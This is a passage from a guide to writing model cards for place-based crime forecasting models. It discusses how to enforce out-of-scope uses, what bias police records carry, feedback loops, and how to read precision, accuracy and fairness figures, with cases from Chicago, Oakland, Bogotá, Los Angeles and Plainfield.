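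Many users misunderstood the scores. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department had identified only 16.3% as confirmed members. The only training material for commanders described version 3, and its description of the inputs was wrong by version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, and nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The department shut the programme down on November 1, 2019.

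The department had approved some of the conflicting uses in writing, so officers were not solely to blame for ignoring the intended use. A model card that limited the score to offers of help would have contradicted those orders, and a careful reader could have pointed out the conflict. However, the card alone would not have settled which document took precedence.

### What gives an exclusion force

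An out-of-scope statement in a model card does not normally bind anyone by itself. Hugging Face tells developers to keep licence details out of the section on uses and link to the licence instead. This keeps the card readable, but if the licence does not repeat the exclusions, a police force can ignore them without breaking any agreement.

A licence can allow a customer to run the software only if they follow limits on its use. To enforce those limits, the developer has to discover breaches and take action against a paying customer, which it has little incentive to do. If the code is public, as CivicScape's was, the developer may not even know who is running it.

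A contract gives the city more control, because the city can bargain over the terms before it pays. The Department of Justice advises forces to make vendors agree to regular evaluation and auditing. Such a clause doesn't bind officers, so the force also needs an internal policy on permitted actions and a commander willing to enforce it. Legislation can go further, as with the European Union's ban on some person-based forecasts, but no law backs most of the exclusions a developer would write.

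Access logs make misuse easier to detect. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended restricting the scores to people who needed them, listing every outside agency with access and monitoring use. A log records who opened a forecast, but not what they did on the street. An auditor could investigate that by comparing stops per patrol hour in the same cells when they were flagged and when they were not. If officers stop more people when a cell is flagged, without finding more crime, they are probably treating the flag as a ground for suspicion. Their own reports might not reveal this. Laperruque describes traffic stops prompted by software whose role emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings.

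A developer might reply that it cannot control how customers use its product, and this is partly true. The developer is not present when officers use the model, and few people would want a software company to supervise the police. In Chicago, the department removed the names from the data the researchers used. It then matched the scores to people itself and chose who could see them.

But the developer controls much of what happens before a forecast reaches the car. It can limit who gets an account, prevent users from exporting the map and put a reminder of the permitted actions on every screen. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can stop sending forecasts. The Chicago researchers had some of this power, because in August 2019 the department still did not have the algorithm and depended on them for new scores. Withholding those scores would not have stopped misuse quickly, though,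 since the department had already used old ones for nearly two and a half years. A place-based forecast goes out of date sooner, but an old map remains somewhat useful because the list of flagged squares can change slowly.

The developer cannot take responsibility for every police stop, but it can write the exclusions into the contract, design the product to fit them and withdraw the service from a force that violates them. If it is unwilling to do any of this, it should state in the card that the exclusions are only advice.

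### The entry for the example city

The model estimates the chance that police will record a burglary, robbery or vehicle crime in one map cell during one hour of the next day. Shift commanders and crime analysts in the city's police department may use it to plan visible patrols and street lighting. The developer tested it only in this city, on records from 2025. Permission to use it expires after 12 months. Officers must not use a forecast as any part of the reason to stop, question or search someone. Nobody may combine it with data about named people or use it in another city. These limits are also in the contract. The department logs access, an outside auditor compares stops in flagged and unflagged hours, and the developer will withdraw the service after a serious breach.

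## Training data: what police records do and do not measure

The example model predicts whether police will record a crime, so the training-data entry has to explain how a crime becomes a record. First, a resident has to report it or an officer has to come across it. The police then have to accept that it is a crime and give it an offence type, a time and a place. Some crimes are never recorded or change category during this process, and this happens more in some parts of a city than in others.

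Most police records begin with a report from the public. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of reports and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But many victims don't report crimes. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites the 2018 US victim survey, which asks households about crimes whether or not they told the police. Victims had reported 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Some who did not report feared reprisals or knew the offender, and others expected the police to find the matter trivial.

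Police do not record every call either. In Kensington, for example, according to the 2024 paper on under-reporting, police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Two areas can therefore show equally little crime on a map for different reasons, and according to the paper, researchers can almost never get the information they need to tell which reason applies.

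Even a recorded crime may have the wrong label. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford report in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019) that the Los Angeles police recorded 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, an error that came to light only in 2015. The forecasts in the Los Angeles trial covered only property crime, so these assaults would not have affected them. But a model of violent crime trained on those records would have learned from thousands of wrong labels.

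Recorded crime can also rise when police and residents work together. Charlotte Gill of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that this cooperation may make residents more willing to report crimes. A forecasting model would count the extra reports as extra crime, and police would send more patrols.

### What the entry should state

"Historical crime data" is a common description of what these models learn from, and it tells a buyer almost nothing. The entry should give:

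- The source systems. Emergency calls, crime reports and arrest records measure different things, and a force may also hold records from its neighbours.
- The period, with exact dates, and how often the developer retrains the model on newer records.
- The offence types, including those left out. Richardson and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of households have been victims of white-collar crime, which the usual "crime map" omits.
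- The origin of the records: what share came from residents, what share officers discovered for themselves, and whether arrests are included.
- Reporting rates by area and by group of victims, from a survey, or a statement that nobody has measured them.
- Missing and corrected records, such as offences that the force reclassified or data it refused to share.
- Any period for which a court, a government investigation or the force itself found unlawful police practice, and whether records from that period are still in the data.
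- Patrol time by area, since the number of crimes that officers find depends on how long they spend looking.

None of this requires the developer to publish records, so confidentiality is a weak reason to leave it out. CivicScape's data audit covered some of these items, but most of them depend on information that only the police force could have, and even the force may not have all of it.

### Drug records in Oakland

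Measuring the bias in police records requires something to compare them with, but no complete list of a city's crimes exists. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) uses drug offences because public health surveys ask people about drug use, which provides a comparison. The full text is in the AI Incident Database.

Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each square of a map of Oakland, California, by combining a 2011 national drug survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who match the real ones demographically. The rate of use was fairly uniform, so the estimates mostly followed population density. In the police records, drug arrests in 2010 instead clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

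Lum and Isaac next ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records and counted how often it would have flagged each square during 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. They then repeated the simulation, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time. They added 20% to the crimes observed in every flagged square and fed the result into the next day's forecast. The algorithm's predictions for flagged squares rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

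One objection is that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that most drug use takes place in private homes or at social events. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This reply is incomplete because street dealing may well cluster and some users travel to it. But dealing would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to produce a 200-fold difference alone, so where police looked almost certainly explains much of the difference.

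The 20% simulation is weaker evidence. Lum and Isaac chose the figure themselves rather than measuring how much more crime officers find in a flagged square. The Markup (2021) points out that the study also used no actual PredPol forecasts. It shows what the algorithm would do if a police force gave it records like these.

### The feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls

Ensign and colleagues analysed the loop mathematically with an urn model. One police officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every crime found so far in A and a black ball for every crime found in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random to decide which area to visit, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime that day, another ball of the same colour goes in. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded, so they add no balls.

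Suppose the two areas have equal crime, and the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to either one. The urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B, perhaps because the force used to patrol A more heavily. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer can expect to visit A 600 times and find 60 crimes, and to visit B 400 times and find 40. The urn then holds 120 red balls and 80 black ones. The force has twice as much data as before, but 60% of the balls are still red, even though only half the crime is in A.

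The split in any single run depends partly on chance. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 and 40, the average share is 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 69%. If it starts with 6 and 4, the average is still 60%, but a run can plausibly end at 30% or 85%. In both cases, sending more patrols does not move the average towards 50%.

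The force can use the records to correct the error if it also knows where the officer went. Sixty finds in 600 visits and 40 finds in 400 visits are both a rate of one in ten. A model given only the finds cannot calculate this rate, so patrol time belongs in the training-data entry.

Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of a find and a visit to B has an 11% chance. The right split would be about 48% of patrols to A and 52% to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn will drift towards sending every patrol to B. B gains balls slightly faster because visits there produce more finds. This leads to more visits to B, and nothing in the process stops the drift at the right split.

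The theorem describes the infinite long run, however, and the drift can be extremely slow. If the urn starts at 60 to 40 in favour of A, a single officer making one visit a day would need about 180 years just to reach an even split. For areas with similar crime rates, the uncorrected initial imbalance is therefore a more practical worry than runaway feedback. The drift is faster when police forces discard old records, because the urn stops growing and each new find changes the balance more.

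A bigger difference in crime also makes patrols concentrate in one area faster. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. They started with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded drug incidents and 379 for the area with the second most, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them. The result was the same when they paired the first area with one chosen at random, which had only 7 recorded incidents even though its estimated drug use was nearly two-thirds as high.

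Residents' reports dampen the loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is. If one area has three times as much crime as the other, reports reflect true crime, and reports get the same weight as crimes officers find, the busier area gets 82% of patrols under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, instead of the correct 75%. For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, the busier one gets 54% instead of 52%.

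These results assume that the officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to past finds there. The Los Angeles system instead always flagged the top-scoring squares. An officer who always went to the area with more balls would never visit B.

### How the weighting correction works

The correction filters the records before they reach the model, without changing the model itself. The program discards a larger share of officer-discovered crimes from areas that officers were more likely to visit. If 60% of patrols go to area A and 40% to area B, it discards 60% of the officer-discovered crimes in A and 40% of those in B.

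In the example with equal crime, the officer finds 60 crimes in A and 40 in B over 1,000 days, and the program keeps 24 from each. Both areas then gain balls at the same rate, so the 60 to 40 imbalance gradually disappears. With true rates of 10% and 11%, the program would keep about 24 finds from A and 26 from B, which is the right ratio. Another version keeps every record and weights each find by one divided by the chance of a visit. The 60 finds from A then count for 60 / 0.6 = 100, and the 40 from B for 40 / 0.4 = 100. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s for samples in which some people are more likely to be picked than others.

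Residents' reports need no such correction, so the program needs records that distinguish crimes officers discovered from crimes residents reported. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split, while the unfiltered ones swung widely and did not settle on it.

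Police can record patrol time. In the Los Angeles trial, officers used the computers in their cars to register when they entered and left a flagged square. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents report it at its true rate, which is a harder condition to meet. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and say their solution may fail without it. If officers search young men in A and chat with shopkeepers in B, an hour of patrol in A will produce more records, and dividing by hours will not remove the difference.

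### The vendors' reply and the Los Angeles arrests

PredPol responded to such criticism by stating in 2017 that its forecasts excluded drug offences, traffic citations and arrests. HunchLab's original developer similarly relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also selected offences whose reporting was less likely to depend on whether police were around.

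This answers much of the urn argument. If every record comes from a resident, patrols add no balls to the urn, and the split settles at each area's share of reported crime. It also makes the Oakland results a poor guide to what PredPol's customers saw, since a burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby.

Lum replied to PredPol that the argument had never depended on arrests. The Oakland data were crime reports and included drug incidents that led to no arrest. In the HRDAG FAQ, she wrote that any set of records will be biased if police or residents document crime more thoroughly in some areas than in others. Excluding drug offences removes the category in which officers' choices matter most, but does not correct uneven reporting by victims.

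*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) looked for bias in arrests from the Los Angeles trial, which randomly determined each day whether officers received a map from the algorithm or from a human analyst. Across the three divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost identical on both kinds of day, and the total number of arrests did not differ significantly. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

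Within the flagged squares, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' squares | Arrests in algorithm's squares | Arrests per recorded crime, analysts | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's greater accuracy, because its squares also had two to three times as much recorded crime as the analysts'. Arrests per recorded crime changed significantly only in Foothill, where they fell. The algorithm's North Hollywood figures are adjusted to the same number of days as the analysts'.

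The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst with this algorithm, for these offences, did not greatly change who was arrested in the division as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the flagged squares. In Southwest's flagged squares, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 while arrests of white people stayed at 6. The statistical test across divisions found no significant change in the ethnic mix of arrests, but it could easily have missed one because so few white people were arrested.

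The comparison also cannot reveal a bias that both maps share. The analysts had the same crime records as the algorithm, so if those records exaggerated crime in one neighbourhood, both could have sent officers there. Dividing arrests by recorded crime does not help, because the records may themselves be biased. Brantingham and colleagues note that they had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest and did not test whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They expect worse results if a force applied the method to arrests or to offences that depend heavily on officers' discretion.

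### When victims in some districts report less

Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns only from victims' reports, as the vendors recommend. They needed reporting rates for each district of a city, which are rare, and found them in a survey of about 10,000 people by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 ranged from 5% to 18% across the 19 districts, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

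They then simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and victimisation rate. They copied the list of simulated crimes and deleted from the copy those that victims in each district would not have reported. This let them compare reported crimes with a complete list, which no police force has. They trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on each list, and every day for 189 days they had it choose the 50 one-kilometre squares of the city where it predicted the most crime. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

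The model gave every district about the right number of hot spots when it used the complete list of crimes. When it used only reported crimes, Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported the crime, got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% did, got 126.1%. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be selected as a hot spot. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each square, had the same problem.

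If 100 crimes take place in a square where 13% of victims report, the police have 13 records. If 60 take place in a square where 28% report, they have about 17, so the safer square ranks higher. The difference in reporting rates is enough to cause this, even without a feedback loop or prejudiced officers.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate corrects the district's total but magnifies random differences between its squares. Akpinar and colleagues tried this and found that most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have eight crimes, and by chance victims report two in one square and none in the other. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 0.13 gives estimates of about 15 and 0. A proper correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough for that.

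Another weakness of surveys is that they usually ask people where they live, not where the crime took place, so a commuter robbed downtown counts towards a suburb's reporting rate. A card that cites a survey should mention this.

Low reporting does not always go with poverty or race. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Kennedy is working and lower class. In an American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. Bogotá's pattern may not hold elsewhere, and the simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting. But a developer who guesses local reporting rates from demographics could easily make the forecasts worse.

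Local figures on crime reporting are so scarce that researchers still do without them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, uses a single reporting rate for every neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a partial substitute that needs only the crime records. The method groups areas with similar crime patterns and looks for those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. A developer could use this to decide where to run a survey, but according to the paper, such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

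### Records from periods of unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues looked for American police forces that had developed or used predictive tools while under investigation or a court-supervised settlement for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. They found 13 jurisdictions. In nine, the forecasting system could have used records from the period of misconduct. There was not enough public information to determine whether this was also true of the other four.

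New Orleans is one of the nine. The US Department of Justice found that its police had made unlawful stops and arrests, used excessive force disproportionately against Black residents, and failed to respond adequately to violence against women. Richardson and colleagues consider the misconduct between 2005 and 2011 extensive enough to cast doubt on all the department's crime data from those years. In 2012 the city began forecasting crime with software from Palantir, a data analysis company. The inputs included police reports, emergency calls and cards that officers filled in after stopping people. No available document indicated that anyone had cleaned the data first. The city cancelled the contract in 2018.

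A federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had made unconstitutional traffic stops of Latino drivers. The office had no forecasting system, but the city of Mesa, which used PredPol, belonged to a regional data-sharing platform that contained the sheriff's records. Richardson and colleagues could not establish whether any of those records reached PredPol. Someone who reviewed only Mesa's own history could miss this problem, so the training data entry should name every source system.

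The study shows that tainted records were available to these systems, but it offers strong evidence of their use in only one, Chicago's Strategic Subjects List. It does not measure how much those records changed any place-based forecast. A false drug arrest, for example, would not affect a model trained only on burglary reports. But police misconduct can also distort victims' reports. Retired New York police commanders described pressure to lower the crime figures, and some officers went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. In Maricopa County, the Department of Justice found that distrust of the sheriff's office had made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, especially in Black neighbourhoods, reported far less crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. These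 effects lower recorded crime, so a model trained on victims' reports may assign too few patrols to people the police have mistreated, whereas one trained on older arrest data would have assigned too many.

Researchers disagree about whether a developer can repair such data. Brantingham has argued for working hard to detect and correct the biases rather than rejecting police data out of hand. Richardson and colleagues doubt that this will succeed, because several kinds of manipulation can affect the same records and nobody knows which records are sound. A developer can at least train the model with and without the suspect years and disclose how many flagged cells change. If many change, the forecasts depend on records that a court or investigator has discredited, but a small number of changes is less informative because the remaining years may have the same fault.

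### The entry for the example city

The developer trained the model on the city police department's crime reports for January 2022 to December 2024, which cover about 53,000 incidents of burglary, robbery and vehicle crime. The developer used no arrest or stop records, no drug offences and no data from other forces. Residents and businesses reported 93% of the incidents, and officers discovered the other 7%. The developer uses patrol cars' location logs to give these discoveries less weight in cells where the cars spent more time.

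In a 2024 survey, victims said they had reported 58% of such crimes to the police. The rate ranged from 41% in the harbour district to 70% in the northern suburbs, and was 39% among recent immigrants. The developer has not corrected for these differences because the survey recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes happened, and its sample was too small to give a rate for each cell. The forecasts therefore probably understate crime in the harbour district.

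In 2022, one police station recorded about 900 burglaries as criminal damage. The department has corrected 640 of these records and cannot identify the rest. A court found that the department's street stops between 2018 and 2020 were unlawful. The training data begin after that period, but people stopped then may still be less willing to call the police, and nobody has measured this.

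## Performance: how often the forecasts are right, and for whom

A developer can normally check forecasts only against police records, so the performance part of a model card reports how well the two agree. On an average test day in the example city, the 48,000 cell-hours divide like this:

| | Crime recorded | No crime recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 2,398 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 45,554 |

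Four common measures are ratios of these numbers. The true positive rate is the share of cell-hours with a recorded crime that the model flagged, which is 30 out of 48, or 62.5%. The false positive rate is the share of the other cell-hours that it flagged, which is 2,398 out of 47,952, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that were right, which is 30 out of 2,428, or about 1.2%. Accuracy is the share of all cell-hours that the model classified correctly, which is 95%.

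### Accuracy of 95%, precision of 1.2%

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95% accuracy, even though a program that never flagged anything would score higher and be useless. That program would be right about 47,952 of the 48,000 cell-hours, or 99.9%, because almost every cell-hour had no incident and each of those counts as a correct forecast when left unflagged.

Precision is low for the same reason. There are 999 cell-hours without a recorded crime for every one with a recorded crime, so a 5% false positive rate produces 80 false flags for each correct one. To still catch 30 crimes with half its flags correct, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.06%.

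One in 81 flags is correct, which is 12 times the rate from picking cell-hours at random. But if police park a car in each flagged cell for fifteen minutes, they spend about 20 hours parked for every correct flag. Covering all 2,428 flags would occupy 25 cars around the clock.

At other thresholds, the example model might produce these results:

| Flag if the chance of a recorded crime exceeds | Crimes caught, of 48 | False flags a day | Precision | Accuracy |
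|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 38 | 5,290 | 0.7% | 89.0% |
| 0.4% | 30 | 2,398 | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 10 | 240 | 4.0% | 99.4% |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | none | 99.9% |

Accuracy rises with each row of the table, even though the model correctly forecasts fewer crimes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a digital card include a slider so readers can see the results at different thresholds. A police force could use it to find the threshold that fits the number of patrol cars it has.

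### What downsampling does to the scores

The thresholds in the table are real probabilities. If the developer downsampled the training data, as CivicScape did, the model's raw scores are not real probabilities, but the developer can correct them with a simple formula.

Suppose the developer keeps every cell-hour with a recorded crime and a random 1% of the rest. Among the cell-hours that score 50%, the reduced data might contain 10 with a crime and 10 without. But those 10 without a crime stand for 1,000 in the full data, so the real chance is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. If s is the score and b is the share of crime-free cell-hours that the developer kept, then

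true probability = b · s / (1 − s + b · s)

With b = 0.01, a score of 90% means a chance of about 8%. A score of 9% means a chance of 0.1%, which is the city average.

The formula assumes that the scores were right for the reduced data. A developer can also adjust scores by comparing them with outcomes. The HunchLab software did this with a smoothing function after training, then converted the calibrated scores into an expected number of crimes for each cell (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*). Whichever method the developer uses, the card should show how closely the resulting forecasts match recorded crime. For example, police should record a crime in about 1% of the cell-hours with a forecast chance of 1%.

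Downsampling the test data is a worse mistake. If the developer discarded 99% of the crime-free cell-hours from the test data too, the example model would appear to make 24 false flags a day instead of 2,398 and to have a precision of 56%. The true and false positive rates would not change, so a reader could catch the mistake only if the card gave the base rate in the test data.

### Two halves of the city

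Suppose the southern half of the example city has 40 of the 48 recorded crimes and the northern half has 8. Each half has 24,000 cell-hours. In both halves, the model catches 62.5% of recorded crimes and one in 81 flags is correct, so it appears to treat the two halves alike.

In the south, the model correctly predicts 25 crimes. At a precision of one in 81, that takes about 2,023 flags, of which 1,998 are false. In the north, it correctly predicts 5 crimes with about 405 flags, of which 400 are false. The false positive rate is 8.3% in the south and 1.7% in the north. On average, the model wrongly flags a southern cell for two hours a day and a northern cell for 24 minutes.

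The developer could instead try to equalise the false positive rates. If both were 5% and the model still caught 62.5% of crimes in each half, a flag would be right one time in 49 in the south and one time in 241 in the north. Northern residents would then get as many pointless patrols as southern residents, even though the north has only a fifth as much recorded crime.

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the model stops making false flags altogether. With r as the base rate, the measures are tied together by arithmetic:

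false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × r / (1 − r)

If the true positive rate and precision are the same in both halves, the false positive rate must be higher in the south, where the base rate is five times higher. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on tools that predict reoffending.

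A developer who writes that the model "performs equally across neighbourhoods" should also name the measure. A commander with few patrol cars will look mainly at precision, and residents will look mainly at the false positive rate, so the card should give both for each area, along with the counts used to calculate them.

Readers will also want results for groups of people, although the model only scores places. A developer can estimate these by weighting each cell by the number of residents from each group and reporting how many hours a day the model flags the home cell of an average member. The same method works for combinations, such as older people in poor households. But small groups need long tests. The northern half has about 240 recorded crimes a month, so in a one-month test, chance alone could move a true positive rate of 62.5% by six percentage points in either direction. In a year-long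 test, chance could move it by less than two points.

Errors in the records affect all these figures. If someone is robbed and tells nobody, a flag on that cell-hour counts as false, and a failure to flag it does not count as a miss. The model can therefore seem to miss few crimes in an area where victims rarely call the police.

Patrols also distort the results. Officers in a flagged cell may deter a crime, which makes a good forecast look wrong. They may also discover a crime that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, making the forecast look more accurate. The best test therefore uses forecasts that nobody acted on.

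### PredPol's forecasts in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, provided such a test by accident. Its police paid $20,500 for a first year of PredPol's software, but officials said the department never used it to direct patrols, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The reporters found the forecasts on an unsecured server and obtained the city's crime reports through a records request.

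The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a forecast as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type, during the predicted shift of about 11 hours, inside a box 600 feet on a side. This was generous to the software, whose own boxes were slightly under 500 feet on a side. The reporters excluded 129 forecasts because an officer had been in the box during the shift, leaving 23,631 between late February and mid-December 2018.

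Fewer than 100 of the forecasts were right, a precision of under 0.5%. Precision was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 recorded crimes of the types it covered, a true positive rate of 10%. When the reporters counted any type of crime as a match, 18% of forecasts were right. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, although many of the matches would be for crimes such as fraud or marijuana possession.

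The forecasts failed partly because there were too many of them. The software made 80 a day, while Plainfield never recorded more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day. Even if the software had predicted all 336 crimes, with one forecast for each, only 1.4% of its forecasts would have been right.

The Markup concludes that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Suppose all 139 recorded robberies and assaults had happened at the roughly 360 places that the software ever flagged. Someone choosing places and shifts at random from that list would have been right about 0.06% of the time. The software was right 0.6% of the time, about nine times as often. For burglary, the same calculation gives 0.05% for random choice and 0.1% for the software. This comparison is rough because some of the places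 overlapped, but it shows why a card needs a baseline. A precision of 0.6% can be much better than chance when the crime is rare and still be of little use to a patrol officer.

Plainfield is also only one small city. The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of when officers had visited the boxes, and no other department supplied more than a day or two of data. When police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the forecasts, PredPol warned them that the software might not work well in places with little crime. The model card should include that warning so that buyers see it before paying. PredPol's website instead quoted a Plainfield sergeant who described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a forecast location.

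### "Around 90 percent accuracy" in Chicago

In 2022 Victor Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts crime a week ahead. Cities Today reported that it did so "with around 90 percent accuracy". Rotaru and colleagues presented the model partly as a way to detect bias in how police respond to crime. Police had not deployed it by May 2024, according to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024).

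The 90% is an average "area under the curve", or AUC, not accuracy as defined above. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. For one small area, it is the chance that a randomly chosen day with a recorded crime gets a higher score than a randomly chosen day without one. Random scores would give 50%. AUC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, so a police force cannot tell from it how many of its flags will be false.

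Rotaru and colleagues also report that the model can flag a median of 78% of events with a false positive rate below 20%. In the example city, a model with rates of 78% and 20% would flag about 37 of the 48 crimes each day and raise roughly 9,600 false flags, so only one flag in 257 would be right.

In Chicago, the researchers report a precision of 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. The gap with the example city is mostly due to the choice of unit. They forecast for a whole day in an area about 1,000 feet across, and left out areas where police recorded crime on fewer than 5% of days. They also counted a forecast as right if the crime came within a day of the forecast date. The base rate in the areas they kept was at least 7%, or 70 times the example city's. These choices are defensible for research, but a commander who read only "90 percent accuracy" would not know about them.

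### What an analyst or a simple map can do

Forecasting software should be compared with what police could do without it. Mohler and colleagues compared their algorithm with human analysts in Kent and Los Angeles, using forecasts that were not sent to officers. They also calculated how many crimes would have fallen inside the squares chosen by a simple map that ranked squares by recorded crimes over the past seven days. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares.

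| Area | Random squares | Seven-day map | Analyst | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |

The algorithm did best in all three areas, beating the analysts by more than chance would normally produce. It still missed at least 90% of crimes. In Southwest, 46 crimes fell inside about 4,700 flagged squares, so roughly one flag in 100 was right, even though each flag lasted 12 hours.

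The baselines were also fairly weak. The analysts did not beat the seven-day map by more than chance could explain. The algorithm learned from a full year of records, but nobody tested it against a simple map based on the same year. Since the algorithm's list of squares barely changed from one day to the next, such a map might have performed almost as well. The trial therefore cannot show how much the aftershock part of the model improved the forecasts.

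Another common measure is the predictive accuracy index, which divides the share of crime caught by the share of land flagged. The algorithm's index was 85 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest. Maidstone division covers 393 square kilometres, much of it countryside with few burglaries, so any sensible choice of squares there will beat the average by a wide margin. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model worked 24 times better in Maidstone. The index is useful for comparing methods in the same city, but a buyer should ignore figures that a vendor quotes from elsewhere.

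### Whether the patrols reduced crime

A precise forecast prevents crime only if police respond to it effectively. A developer can use old records to measure how well a model predicts crime, but measuring its effect on crime requires a field trial, ideally one that randomly assigns who gets the forecasts.

The Los Angeles trial produced the most favourable result. Mohler and colleagues estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's squares led to about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction. The estimated effect of patrols in the analysts' squares was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Two of the co-authors had founded PredPol, and three others were on its advisory board.

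The 7.4% figure compares crime under patrols in the algorithm's squares with an estimate of crime under no directed patrol. A buyer wants to know whether the algorithm beats the analyst, and the evidence for that is weak because chance could easily explain the difference between their two estimates. The trial chose each day's map at random, but not the time officers spent in the squares. Officers may have had more free time on days with less crime, which would produce the same pattern of more patrol time and less crime even if the patrols did nothing.

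Directly comparing days that used the algorithm's map with days that used the analyst's avoids this problem. The Foothill division recorded 346 of the relevant crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. These figures show no benefit from the algorithm, though the counts vary enough from day to day that a modest one could have gone undetected.

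A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closer to answering the buyer's question of whether a forecasting model helps police reduce crime. Three police districts received maps from a statistical model, and three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations against property crime. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with the model.

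Shreveport's maps marked a block in red if it had at least a 60% chance of a property crime in the next month. A 60% chance over 30 days works out at only about 0.13% an hour, so the forecasts were less certain than they sound when compared with the example model's 1.2%. The list of red blocks also changed little from month to month.

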